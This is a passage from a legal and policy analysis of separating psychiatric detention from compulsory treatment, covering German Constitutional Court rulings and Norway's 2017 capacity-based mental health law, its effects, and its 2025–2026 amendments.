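Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has given the fullest defence of separating the power to detain from the power to treat. Its *Order of the Second Senate of 23 March 2011* (2 BvR 882/09) concerned a man with a delusional disorder who had beaten his sleeping wife with a wine bottle, tried to suffocate her, and then beaten his daughter with another bottle. A criminal court sent him to a psychiatric hospital in 1999. He took an antipsychotic for about two months, then refused it because of the side effects. In 2005 an outside expert said that he was still psychotic and that only antipsychotics could improve his condition. The following year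 the hospital told him it would inject him, against his will if necessary.

The Constitutional Court decided in his favour. Its argument on public safety was this:

1. Forcing antipsychotics on someone is a particularly serious interference with the body, and the drugs also act on the mind.
2. The state therefore needs a reason that detention alone cannot satisfy.
3. The public needs protection from crimes that the person might commit after release.
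4. Keeping him in hospital without treatment protects the public just as well.
5. Public protection therefore cannot justify the injections.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted one reason for treating a detained person against his will. If he cannot recognise his illness, or cannot act on that recognition, he may be unable to pursue his own interest in being released. The state may then treat him to help him regain his freedom, provided it has first tried to win his agreement, nothing milder will work, and the treatment is likely to succeed. Someone independent of the hospital must also review the decision beforehand. The court struck down the provision in Rhineland-Palatinate's law because it did not require incapacity or provide adequate safeguards. A person who can make the decision has what the court called the "freedom to be ill", even if others think his choice unreasonable.

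This is a strong argument about people who are already locked up, but it depends on the state being able to keep detaining them, and it offers no way to protect the public from a patient in the community. It also treats detention as a sufficient alternative to medication, although losing one's liberty for decades may be worse than a monthly injection. The court answered that the patient should decide which he would rather bear. That is persuasive if he can really compare the two, so the quality of the capacity assessment matters a great deal.

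Tanja Henking, a lawyer at Ruhr University Bochum, explained in Medical Xpress' *The right to say "No"* (2015) that after the German ruling doctors could still medicate a psychotic patient against their will, but only under stricter conditions.

#### Advance refusals and safety on the ward

Ten years later, the court considered the case of a man who had refused treatment in advance, writing in January 2015 that no doctor or carer could give him antipsychotics against his will. That October a court placed him in a secure psychiatric unit as an offender. The hospital later diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and asked to treat him by force, to protect him from irreversible brain damage. The lower courts accepted that his document was valid but thought his health and his prospects of release outweighed it.

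The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021), in case 2 BvR 1866/17, held that if a person refused treatment while he could understand the implications, the state may not override him for his own good, even if he will probably stay in hospital much longer as a result. Judges must first establish that he had capacity when he wrote the advance refusal, then check that it is specific enough and covers his actual situation, including the possibility of lasting illness and continued detention. If doubt remains about his capacity, they generally resolve it in his favour. These checks make an advance refusal much harder to establish in Germany than in Ontario, where a remark can bind a hospital.

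The court also set a limit on the right to refuse treatment that it had not spelled out in 2011. Detaining a patient protects people outside the hospital, but not his nurses and fellow patients. Their safety can justify forced treatment even if he has validly refused it, because, in the court's words, "the rights of others are not at the patient's disposal". Any law allowing this must restrict it to what is absolutely necessary. The court did not decide whether this patient was dangerous enough, since the hospital had asked to treat him only for his own benefit.

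A risk exception for patients who are violent in hospital fits poorly with a strict separation between detention based on risk and treatment based on capacity. Someone who is dangerous in the community keeps the right to refuse drugs, but someone who attacks a nurse may lose it. The difference makes sense if the test is whether detention has already removed the danger. It also gives hospitals an incentive to describe difficult patients as violent, so the courts need evidence of actual risk on the ward. In the Ontario cases, that evidence would have been strong for Sevels, whom staff kept in seclusion for 404 days before his psychiatrist asked a court for permission to treat him, but weak for Starson, who had never physically harmed anyone except when resisting forced medication.

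### Respect for a choice, or a hospital used as a prison

The case for separating detention from treatment began with American civil rights advocates. As Gratzer explains, they argued that since a voluntary patient could refuse treatment unless he was incompetent, an involuntary patient should have a similar right. A person can be detained without losing control over his own body, and prisoners generally keep the right to refuse medical treatment.

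Defenders of the split add that a refusal can be reasonable even if it leads to confinement. Starson said that previous medication had made him miserable and that he needed his full mental powers for physics, and he alone would have had to live with the side effects. A psychiatrist may think he was wrong about what he could achieve without the drugs, but people with capacity often give up comfort or safety for work that others think hopeless.

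The best-known reply comes from McLachlin's 2005 lecture *Medicine and the Law*. She described a cruel paradox in which freedom to refuse medication leads to confinement and continued illness, and asked, "Is this true autonomy?" Critics also point out that the state holds these patients in hospitals because they are ill, and that if staff may not treat the illness, they are left guarding people in beds that could go to patients who want help. Solomon and colleagues add that delaying treatment may worsen the long-term outlook, since research links longer untreated psychosis to poorer recovery.

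Those arguments are strongest for patients who have lost capacity and remain untreated because of an old refusal or a slow appeal. They are weaker for a patient who still understands the choice and would make it again. It is accurate to call the hospital a prison for him. That may show that the state should not hold him in a hospital, but it does not show that forced injections would respect him more.

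Szmukler, Daw and Dawson rejected the split, which keeps a power to detain that they consider discriminatory and removes treatment that might shorten detention. A critic who favours risk-based law would object to the loss of treatment, and a supporter of a strict capacity-only rule would object to the detention. The compromise does protect patients from forced treatment, which many of them fear more than detention.

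Mr A's case shows how odd the results can be. Suppose a court found him not criminally responsible for the assault, and he recovered in a secure hospital and then refused further tablets. In Ontario, the review board would have to discharge him if he no longer posed a significant threat, even if he still refused the tablets. If it thought a relapse would make him dangerous, it could keep him in hospital while he was well, but his doctors could not give him the drug that would probably keep him well. Even after he relapsed and lost capacity, his earlier refusal might prevent them from treating him. A German hospital would face the same obstacle if his refusal was in writing and specific enough, unless he endangered people on the ward. In New York, doctors could ask a court for permission to treat him once he lost capacity. Under a strict capacity-only law, he would not be detained while he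 had capacity.

The split would change much less for Mr B, since therapy cannot work without his cooperation, whatever the law. His position would resemble that of people in Germany who are detained after serving their sentences. The state must at least offer them therapy.

### Offering release in return for treatment

A detained patient who may refuse treatment usually knows that accepting it could get him out sooner. Whether this makes his consent involuntary depends partly on what the hospital controls. The German court ruled in 2011 that consent does not count if staff obtain it through undue pressure, such as by threatening disadvantages that do not necessarily follow from leaving the patient's condition untreated. A doctor may therefore tell a patient that he will probably remain dangerous without the drug and that a court is unlikely to release him while he is, but she may not threaten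 to take away his visits or single room if he refuses, because nothing about his illness makes that necessary.

This is a useful rule, but it assumes that the detention itself is legitimate. A common way to distinguish an offer from a threat is to ask whether the proposal would leave the person better or worse off than he is entitled to be. If the state is entitled to hold Mr A because he is dangerous, releasing him when he accepts treatment improves his position, and the proposal is an offer. If he should be at home, as supporters of a strict capacity-only rule believe, the state is withholding freedom he is already entitled to until he takes a drug, and the proposal is a threat. Whether the proposal is coercive therefore depends on whether detaining capable people is justified, so the argument about coercion cannot settle that question.

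Even a genuine offer of release in return for treatment can put heavy pressure on a patient. Someone who faces years in hospital may accept side effects that he would refuse at home. That alone does not make his consent invalid, since people with cancer accept unpleasant drugs under worse pressure. But unlike cancer, his continued detention is a review board's decision, so the board has to be able to justify linking his release to treatment.

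Canadian law partly does this by making release depend on risk. A review board must discharge someone who is no longer a significant threat, even if he still has serious symptoms and takes no medication. The board can make treatment a condition only if the patient, or the person who decides for him, has consented and the treatment is reasonable and necessary in his interests. A patient with capacity could therefore agree to monthly injections as part of a discharge plan. If he later stopped, the board could reconsider whether he was safe to live outside hospital, but stopping alone would not prove he was dangerous.

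In practice the difference may be hard for the patient to see. If his doctors think only drugs will make him safe, a test of risk works much like a requirement to take them. A hospital can reduce the pressure by offering a choice of drugs and doses, and by letting him show through supervised leave that he can manage without any. For someone like Mr A, whose risk depends on a relapse that may take months to appear, a trial without drugs would have to be long, and he would have to spend it detained or closely supervised while he was well.

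## Norway since 2017

Germany and Ontario let hospitals detain dangerous patients whom they may not treat. Norway requires a lack of capacity for both detention and compulsory treatment, with one exception for danger that applies to both. The law has been in force long enough to study how a capacity rule with a risk exception works in practice.

### The rule and its exception

Since 1 September 2017, a Norwegian hospital has been able to detain a patient, place him under a community order or treat him without consent only if he lacks capacity. He must also have a severe mental disorder, meaning psychosis or a similarly disabling condition, and must either need treatment or be dangerous. The capacity condition does not apply if there is an imminent and serious danger to his own life or to someone else's life or health. The hospital may then detain him and, by a separate decision, medicate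 him, even if he has capacity and refuses. The exception covers serious danger to other people's health, but it covers danger to the patient's own health only if his life is at risk.

Parliament supported the reform unanimously. An expert committee that reviewed it for the Norwegian government in 2023 said its main purpose was to stop hospitals from imposing long-term medication on people who could decide for themselves. Mr A can decide for himself, but whether the reform frees him depends on how the courts read the exception, and they have read it quite broadly.

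Norway's Supreme Court held in 2001 that "imminent" danger, as the term is usually translated, need not arise within any particular time. It must be real and foreseeable, for example because it has shown itself before. The expert committee said that the danger ground might cover a person who was very dangerous during an earlier psychosis and would very probably return to the same way of thinking without compulsory care. In 2014 the Supreme Court applied the ground to a man with schizophrenia who would probably have cut off contact with psychiatric services if released. The judges thought that weekly follow-up by experienced staff could catch the return of symptoms that might make him violent again. The danger becomes less foreseeable as time passes, and a patient can also cite a new understanding of his past violence or a change in his drug use as evidence against it.

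Danger to health includes danger to mental health. Appeal courts have accepted that threats can be enough if they are likely to cause real fear, even when the patient is less likely to carry them out. One court also counted the psychological strain on strangers whom a patient had hit and pulled by the hair in the street, although none of them was seriously injured.

A Norwegian hospital could therefore probably keep Mr A on medication under a community order, despite his capacity, if the assault was recent and a relapse was likely. His frankness about the assault would help him, but his plan to stop the drug would count against him. The reform was meant to let people like him refuse treatment, but the danger exception may remove that right. Mr B's threats could easily meet the danger ground, but the law would not cover him unless his personality disorder disabled him as badly as a psychosis,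 and few personality disorders do.

### More compulsion after the reform

The government expected hospitals to use less compulsion and to end it sooner. Compulsion fell for a short time and then rose:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary admissions | 8,056 | 7,609 | 7,994 | 8,932 | 9,401 |
| Patients admitted involuntarily | 5,794 | 5,543 | 5,721 | 6,120 | 6,660 |
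| Discharges to a community order | 2,498 | 2,261 | 2,462 | 3,099 | 3,166 |

Allowing for population growth, hospitals made 10% more involuntary admissions in 2022 than in 2016, and 17% more people were under a community order at some point in the year. Decisions to treat without consent nearly tripled, to almost 10,000, and the number of patients subject to them rose by 80% relative to population. The Directorate of Health took these figures from national registers for the expert committee.

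The rise in treatment decisions is poor evidence that staff used more force. Since 2007 the law had required a formal decision for any seriously ill patient who lacked capacity, even one who cooperated. In 2018 hospital staff told researchers they usually made such decisions only when a patient resisted. When the researchers asked again in 2022–23, most of the staff responsible for these decisions knew about the duty, and several thought the health authorities had strongly emphasised it. Many of the new decisions therefore probably concern people who were already taking the same drugs without a formal decision. The same change in recording may have increased the number of community orders, because a hospital can make a treatment decision only for a patient under compulsory care.

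Involuntary admissions rose partly because hospitals brought back more people who were already under community orders. The committee estimated that these returns made up 60–65% of the growth up to 2021. First-time decisions to impose compulsory care grew by only 4% more than the population over the same period.

Compulsion may also have become harder to start. In 2022 hospitals declined to impose compulsion in about 5,400 cases that outside doctors had referred for it, 14% more per head than in 2016. In 69% of these cases the patient left the hospital within 48 hours. The capacity rule may explain some of this, but drug use disorders were the most common main diagnosis among these patients. Someone who is psychotic after taking amphetamines can recover within a day, and may then have no severe mental disorder to treat, regardless of the capacity rule.

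Norway introduced the rule everywhere on the same day, so there is no region without it for comparison. Other things changed at the same time. Hospitals had been closing psychiatric beds for many years, halving the number for adults in about two decades. Synthetic drugs became easier to get. The largest yearly rise in involuntary admissions came in 2020, when the pandemic restricted ordinary services. Patients, including voluntary ones, were also more likely than before to have visited an emergency clinic in the month before admission without getting a bed. A shortage of beds can explain this change among voluntary patients, but a capacity test cannot.

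The committee thought that under the capacity rule, some patients had probably regained capacity, stopped a treatment that was working and relapsed, and that nervous clinicians had sometimes wrongly judged patients to have capacity. About 1,100 of the 9,700 people referred for or admitted to compulsory care in 2021 had at least five emergency admissions within a year, a group that had grown slightly since 2017. But the registers do not record when compulsory care ends or how ill patients are when it begins, so they cannot show how many of these people were discharged too early because of the rule. The committee was more worried about the loss of beds and the lack of voluntary alternatives, and recommended keeping the rule.

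### Community orders in two hospital areas

The best test of the rule's direct effect used patients' records, which show when an order ended. Researchers examined all 921 new community orders, given to 760 patients, at the University Hospital of North Norway and Akershus University Hospital from 2015 to 2019. They compared the two years before 2017 with the two years after it. The two hospitals serve about 16% of Norwegian adults.

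The rate of new orders barely changed, with a median of 7.4 per 100,000 adults per quarter before the reform and 7.5 after it. The median length of an order fell from 175 days to 158, which could easily have been chance. But the number of people under an order at any one time fell by about a quarter, from 57.8 to 43.0 per 100,000. Most of that fall came during 2017, before and just after the law took effect, when hospitals ended orders at about twice the usual rate. The researchers think that clinicians reviewed their long-term patients and released those they expected to have capacity.

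The clearest sign that the rule freed people like Mr A is that clinicians gave capacity as a reason for ending an order in 31.6% of cases after the reform, up from 0.8% before. Some of those orders might have ended anyway for another recorded reason, since the overall rate at which orders ended rose by only 24%. The study also stopped in 2019, and national figures show that the number of people under orders rose strongly from 2018.

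The health authorities had feared that doctors would call more patients dangerous to get round the capacity rule, but the share of new orders that cited danger did not rise by a statistically significant amount in these two areas. It was 11.3% before the reform and 13.4% after it. Danger was the only ground in about 1% of cases throughout.

### What staff and families noticed

Jorem, Førde and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of introducing a capacity-based mental health law in Norway*, looked for effects that registers do not record. They interviewed 60 people in 2018, including psychiatrists, general practitioners, lawyers on supervisory bodies, patients and relatives, and 26 of them again in 2022–23.

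Most participants thought the law had made them more aware of patients' rights. Clinicians described longer conversations in which they asked patients how they saw their own situation, and some believed this had improved trust. Hospital specialists also said it was now harder to admit people before they became severely ill and to keep them once they regained capacity. Patients on the borderline of capacity were more likely to go untreated. Primary care and families took on more of the work, but families said the health services did not involve them any more than before.

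These accounts explain how the rule could improve care for one patient and delay it for another, but not how often either happened. National organisations and earlier participants recommended most of the people interviewed, and the researchers chose them for their experience of compulsion. Only four were patients, and more than half of the original group did not take part in the second round. Jorem and colleagues also list bed closures and the pandemic among the possible causes of what the participants described.

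### Violence and police work

The government asked the expert committee whether the reform had led to more violence, and the committee could not determine whether it had. Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, provided the main evidence for an increase. It counted 53% more people with severe mental illness who killed or tried to kill someone in 2018–2021 than in 2014–2017. The number of other perpetrators rose by 23%.

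The committee thought Kripos had drawn too much from small numbers that vary from year to year. The percentages imply that the mentally ill group grew from roughly 60 people in the first four years to 90 in the second. If it had grown only as fast as the other group, it would have reached about 73, so the excess is about 17 people over four years. Kripos itself noted that the difference was in attempted killings, not completed ones. Even if the whole excess is real, the figures do not show how many people had capacity, or how many had left hospital because they had it.

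The evidence on police work is somewhat stronger. The number of psychiatry-related assignments logged by the police rose by 40%, from 37,130 in 2016 to 51,987 in 2021. Requests to assist the health service rose by about 60%, from 11,425 to 18,377. Officers carried weapons on 3.9% of psychiatric assignments in 2016 and 5.4% in 2020. The committee accepted that the need for police help had probably increased.

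But police officers can log one assignment under several codes, and they used more codes per assignment in 2021 than in 2016. The log also does not separate mental illness from intoxication. Armed and unarmed psychiatric assignments seem to have been rising at a similar pace before 2016, which weakens the case for blaming a law that took effect in 2017. Another official committee, on police use of force, found little to suggest a clear causal link with the reform and pointed to the closure of beds. The expert committee concluded that the capacity rule was one of several factors that may have contributed to both violence and police work. It also thought that strict use of the rule, combined with political pressure to reduce compulsion, might have let some potentially violent patients avoid treatment.

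### An exception that clinicians underuse

The committee concluded that the exception for danger to others gave hospitals enough room to protect the public, but that clinicians were not using it fully. National registers listed danger to others for 467 involuntary patients in 2016 and 674 in 2018. The number then levelled off, with 665 in 2020. Later figures are unusable because hospitals changed their record systems.

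Doctors were already reluctant to record danger before the reform, but this made little difference until 2017 because the need for treatment was usually enough to justify compulsion. Compulsion based on that need must now end when the patient regains capacity, unless it is also based on danger.

Clinicians also complained that the law was unclear. One hospital trust told the committee that the danger ground was poorly defined, with little guidance or case law. Members of the supervisory bodies thought hospitals' assessments of violence risk were generally poor. Doctors seem to have set a higher threshold for danger than the appeal courts, which have accepted fairly minor assaults and serious threats as sufficient.

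A hospital that is reluctant to use the danger ground may still misjudge who is dangerous. Without proper assessments, it may avoid labelling a harmless patient dangerous but also release a dangerous one. The committee therefore wanted better assessments more than greater use of compulsion. It warned that frequent use of the danger ground would stigmatise patients, damage their trust in the services and lead to compulsion for more people who would never hurt anyone.

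About 40% of patients had no outpatient contact with psychiatric services in the month after they left hospital, as did more than 50% of those the hospital had declined to place under compulsion. A patient with capacity who goes home may therefore have nobody monitoring them for relapse.

### Psychiatric beds and public protection

Some Norwegian courts have overlooked the exception for people who are dangerous to others. In a 2018 case, an appeal court sentenced an offender to compulsory psychiatric care partly because he had capacity, which it believed ruled out ordinary compulsion. The expert committee pointed out that ordinary compulsion would have remained possible if he was dangerous. The court that sentenced the Kongsberg killer thought he might regain capacity and refuse treatment, and doubted that an under-resourced health service would protect the public. Judges who doubt that civil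 compulsion will keep dangerous people detained have a reason to use the criminal law instead.

Kilden, Holst and Hartberg argue in *The 'forensication' of mental health care in Norway* that psychiatric services are doing more and more of the justice system's work. For over 150 years, hospitals could decide whether to admit mentally ill offenders, until a reform in 2002 gave that decision to the courts. Officials expected about 20 new sentences a year and a stable total of about 160 people. The courts passed an average of 18 a year until 2016 but have averaged 50 a year since then, and the total now exceeds 400.

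The argument about beds goes like this:

1. Courts order this care mainly to prevent crime, and hospitals must accept the person whether or not he is the patient who would benefit most from the bed.
2. Hospitals have too few beds, so each long-term court-ordered patient leaves less room for patients whom doctors want to admit.
3. Some of the people who go without a bed become more ill, and a few of them commit offences.
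4. Courts then sentence those people to compulsory care, and they take up more beds.

The first two steps are well supported. At the turn of 2019–20, court-ordered patients occupied nearly 30% of the beds in regional secure units and half of those in local ones. Nobody has measured how many people have completed the whole cycle. The expert committee objected to describing court-ordered patients as taking beds from others, because they are seriously ill and would be entitled to psychiatric care even without a sentence. Around half of court-ordered patients live outside hospital.

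It is unclear how much the capacity rule contributed to the growth in court-ordered care. Kilden and colleagues mention the rule alongside changes to the insanity rules and a 2016 law that let courts order care for repeated, particularly bothersome offences. The 2016 law directly explains only part of the growth. The number of people under court-ordered care rose from 181 in 2016 to 315 in 2021, and 26 of those 315 were under the new kind of order. The rest had committed or attempted more serious offences. The committee was very worried by a forecast of about 440 people at the end of 2023 and 1,000 ten years later, though it did not know the assumptions behind the forecast.

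If hospitals release a few capable patients under the civil law and those patients then offend, the criminal courts may hold them for much longer than the hospitals would have. The available figures do not show whether such cases or other causes explain the rise in court orders. If other causes explain it, the rise should not count against the capacity rule.

### The changes of June 2026

Parliament kept the rule but amended it in spring 2025, following most of the committee's recommendations. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 41 (2024–2025)* (2025), the text it passed, makes it easier to find that a patient lacks capacity. Assessors previously had to find that the patient "obviously" lacked it. The amendment requires only that he more likely than not cannot understand what the decision is about and what its consequences will be. English law also decides capacity on the balance of probabilities. The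 committee thought the old standard suited consent to physical treatment better than refusal of psychiatric care.

The lower standard affects borderline patients, whom doctors used to release when in doubt. It does not affect Mr A, whose capacity is not in doubt. It also makes it more likely that assessors will wrongly override patients who have capacity, because an assessor may now override a refusal while thinking there is a 40% chance that the patient can decide. The committee's advice that a patient must understand more when the consequences are more serious could lead to more of these mistakes.

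The other main change is that if a patient is or has been violent or threatening, the responsible clinician must now consider whether he poses an imminent and serious danger to others. The clinician must also consider whether to carry out a full assessment of violence risk, draw up a plan for managing it, and ask relatives, the municipality or other services for information. This should prevent a hospital from holding a dangerous patient on the ground of incapacity alone, then having no grounds to hold him when he regains capacity. In Mr A's case, the old assault would trigger the duty even if he was calm and well.

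*Informasjon og invitasjon til webinar om endringer i psykisk helsevernloven* (2026), a letter from the Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) to hospitals and municipalities, set out the other changes that would apply from 1 June 2026. Health staff may share information about an imminently dangerous patient with each other even if he objects. A capable patient with a severe mental disorder can no longer keep his closest relatives uninformed if he is a danger to others. This last change would have mattered in Kongsberg, where the patient did not want the hospital to contact his parents.

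Doctors may also now treat a seriously ill patient without a compulsory order if the patient lacks capacity and does not resist. A supervisory commission must check the decision at the start and every six months. Official figures for community orders and treatment decisions will probably fall as a result, even if the same people receive the same drugs. A fall after June 2026 will therefore be as hard to interpret as the rise after 2017.

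### The attempt to repeal the rule

Early in 2026, four members of the right-wing Progress Party proposed removing the capacity condition and restoring the law as it was before 2017. In the health committee's response, Stortinget's *Innst. 189 S (2025–2026)* (2026), members from Labour, the Conservatives, the Socialist Left, the Red Party and the Christian Democrats recommended on 24 March that parliament reject the proposal. Only the Progress Party and the Centre Party supported removing the condition. The five parties against the proposal hold a clear majority of seats, so it had little chance in the full chamber. Parliament had considered the same idea in April 2025 but did not adopt it.

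The two parties in favour of repeal argued that the warnings of 2017 had proved correct. They said that patients were starting treatment too late, the police were doing more psychiatric work, and compulsion had increased. They cited the supervisory commissions' report for 2024, which found 24% more compulsory care than five years earlier. They accepted that a shortage of beds and outpatient care had also contributed. This weakens the case for repeal, which would let hospitals keep patients with capacity for longer but would not add beds.

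Repealing the capacity criterion would do less for public safety than its supporters implied, because the danger exception already allows compulsion of capable patients who seriously endanger others. Repeal would mainly affect capable patients who need treatment but do not meet the danger ground. Some of them may become dangerous later, which early treatment might prevent. But many others would have to take drugs they had refused for good reasons, as patients did before 2017.

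The Conservatives worried that the lower standard of proof would increase compulsion further, but they opposed repeal because they did not want to change the law back and forth in such a sensitive area. The health minister, Jan Christian Vestre, also opposed repeal. In a letter to the committee, Helse- og omsorgsdepartementet's *Dokument 8:85 S (2025-2026)* (2026), Vestre argued that the government had followed the effects of the reform closely and adjusted it, and that the capacity rule helped Norway meet its obligations under the CRPD.

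#### The disability convention in Norwegian law

Shortly before Christmas 2025, parliament voted to incorporate the CRPD into Norway's Human Rights Act. Once incorporated, the convention prevails over conflicting legislation. The Centre Party replied to Vestre by citing Norway's declaration on ratification, in which the state interpreted the convention as allowing compulsory treatment as a last resort. On that interpretation, the law before 2017 would also comply, and the capacity rule is a political choice.

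The committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would reject both versions of the law, and would object to the danger exception as much as to the capacity rule. Norwegian courts give great weight to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights but have not settled how much to give the committee's views. The expert committee noted that refusing all compulsion could in some cases breach the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights and the Norwegian constitution. Incorporating the UN convention into Norwegian law will probably give patients a new argument in court without deciding the result. The danger exception is more open to legal challenge than the capacity rule, because it lets the state override a capable person's refusal only if that person has a severe mental disorder.

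#### The evaluation still to come

The Centre Party proposed an evaluation when parliament passed the reform and again in 2021, but parliament rejected it both times. Researchers therefore had to study the reform's effects using registers designed for other purposes. In April 2025 a majority adopted a Conservative proposal to evaluate compulsion in the health and care services, with particular attention to the changes in the rules on capacity. The evaluation should begin within three years of the amendments taking effect, that is, by June 2029.

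The evaluation would need to follow patients who left hospital because they had regained capacity, and record whether anyone had assessed how dangerous they were, whether they relapsed, and whether they hurt anyone. It would also need to count the patients with capacity whom hospitals held as dangerous, and record how long they were held. Norway has had such patients since 2017, but its national statistics still do not show how many there are. Counting compulsory orders will not be enough, because Norway has often changed what counts as one.
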